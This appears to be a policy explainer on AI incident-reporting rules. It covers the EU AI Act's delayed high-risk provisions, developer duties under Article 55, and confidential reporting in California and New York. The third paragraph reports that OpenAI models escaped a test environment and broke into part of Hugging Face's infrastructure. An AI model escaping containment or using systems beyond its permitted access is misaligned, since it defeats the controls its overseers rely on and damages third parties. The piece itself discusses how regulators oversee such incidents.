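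Who has to report also depends on the type of system. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk, so the duty applies to few systems until the new date. Even after that, it probably won't cover the insurer's chatbot, because the high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for health insurance, but not a chatbot that explains a plan.

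The developer of the underlying model may still have to report under Article 55, which became enforceable in August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). But the developer might never learn that one of the insurer's members went to hospital, so the insurer's contract should require each company to tell the other about serious injuries. The position is simpler when one company makes both the model and the product. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus puts such systems under the EU's AI Office, along with AI built into the largest online platforms. That would include ChatGPT and Grok on X.

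The wiki incident showed the difference between the American and European rules. No US law required OpenAI to disclose it, according to Fortune (2026), while the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't give the date. OpenAI also reported a more serious case to the AI Office, in which its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Since the EU's definition depends on the damage done, an escape that harmed nobody could easily fall outside it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed.

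Other companies may learn little from the incidents that developers do report. California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the versions that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). It is unclear what the reports will lead to, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California will start publishing summaries in 2027. New York's reports are also confidential, and its first annual summary of anonymised, combined information is due in 2028.
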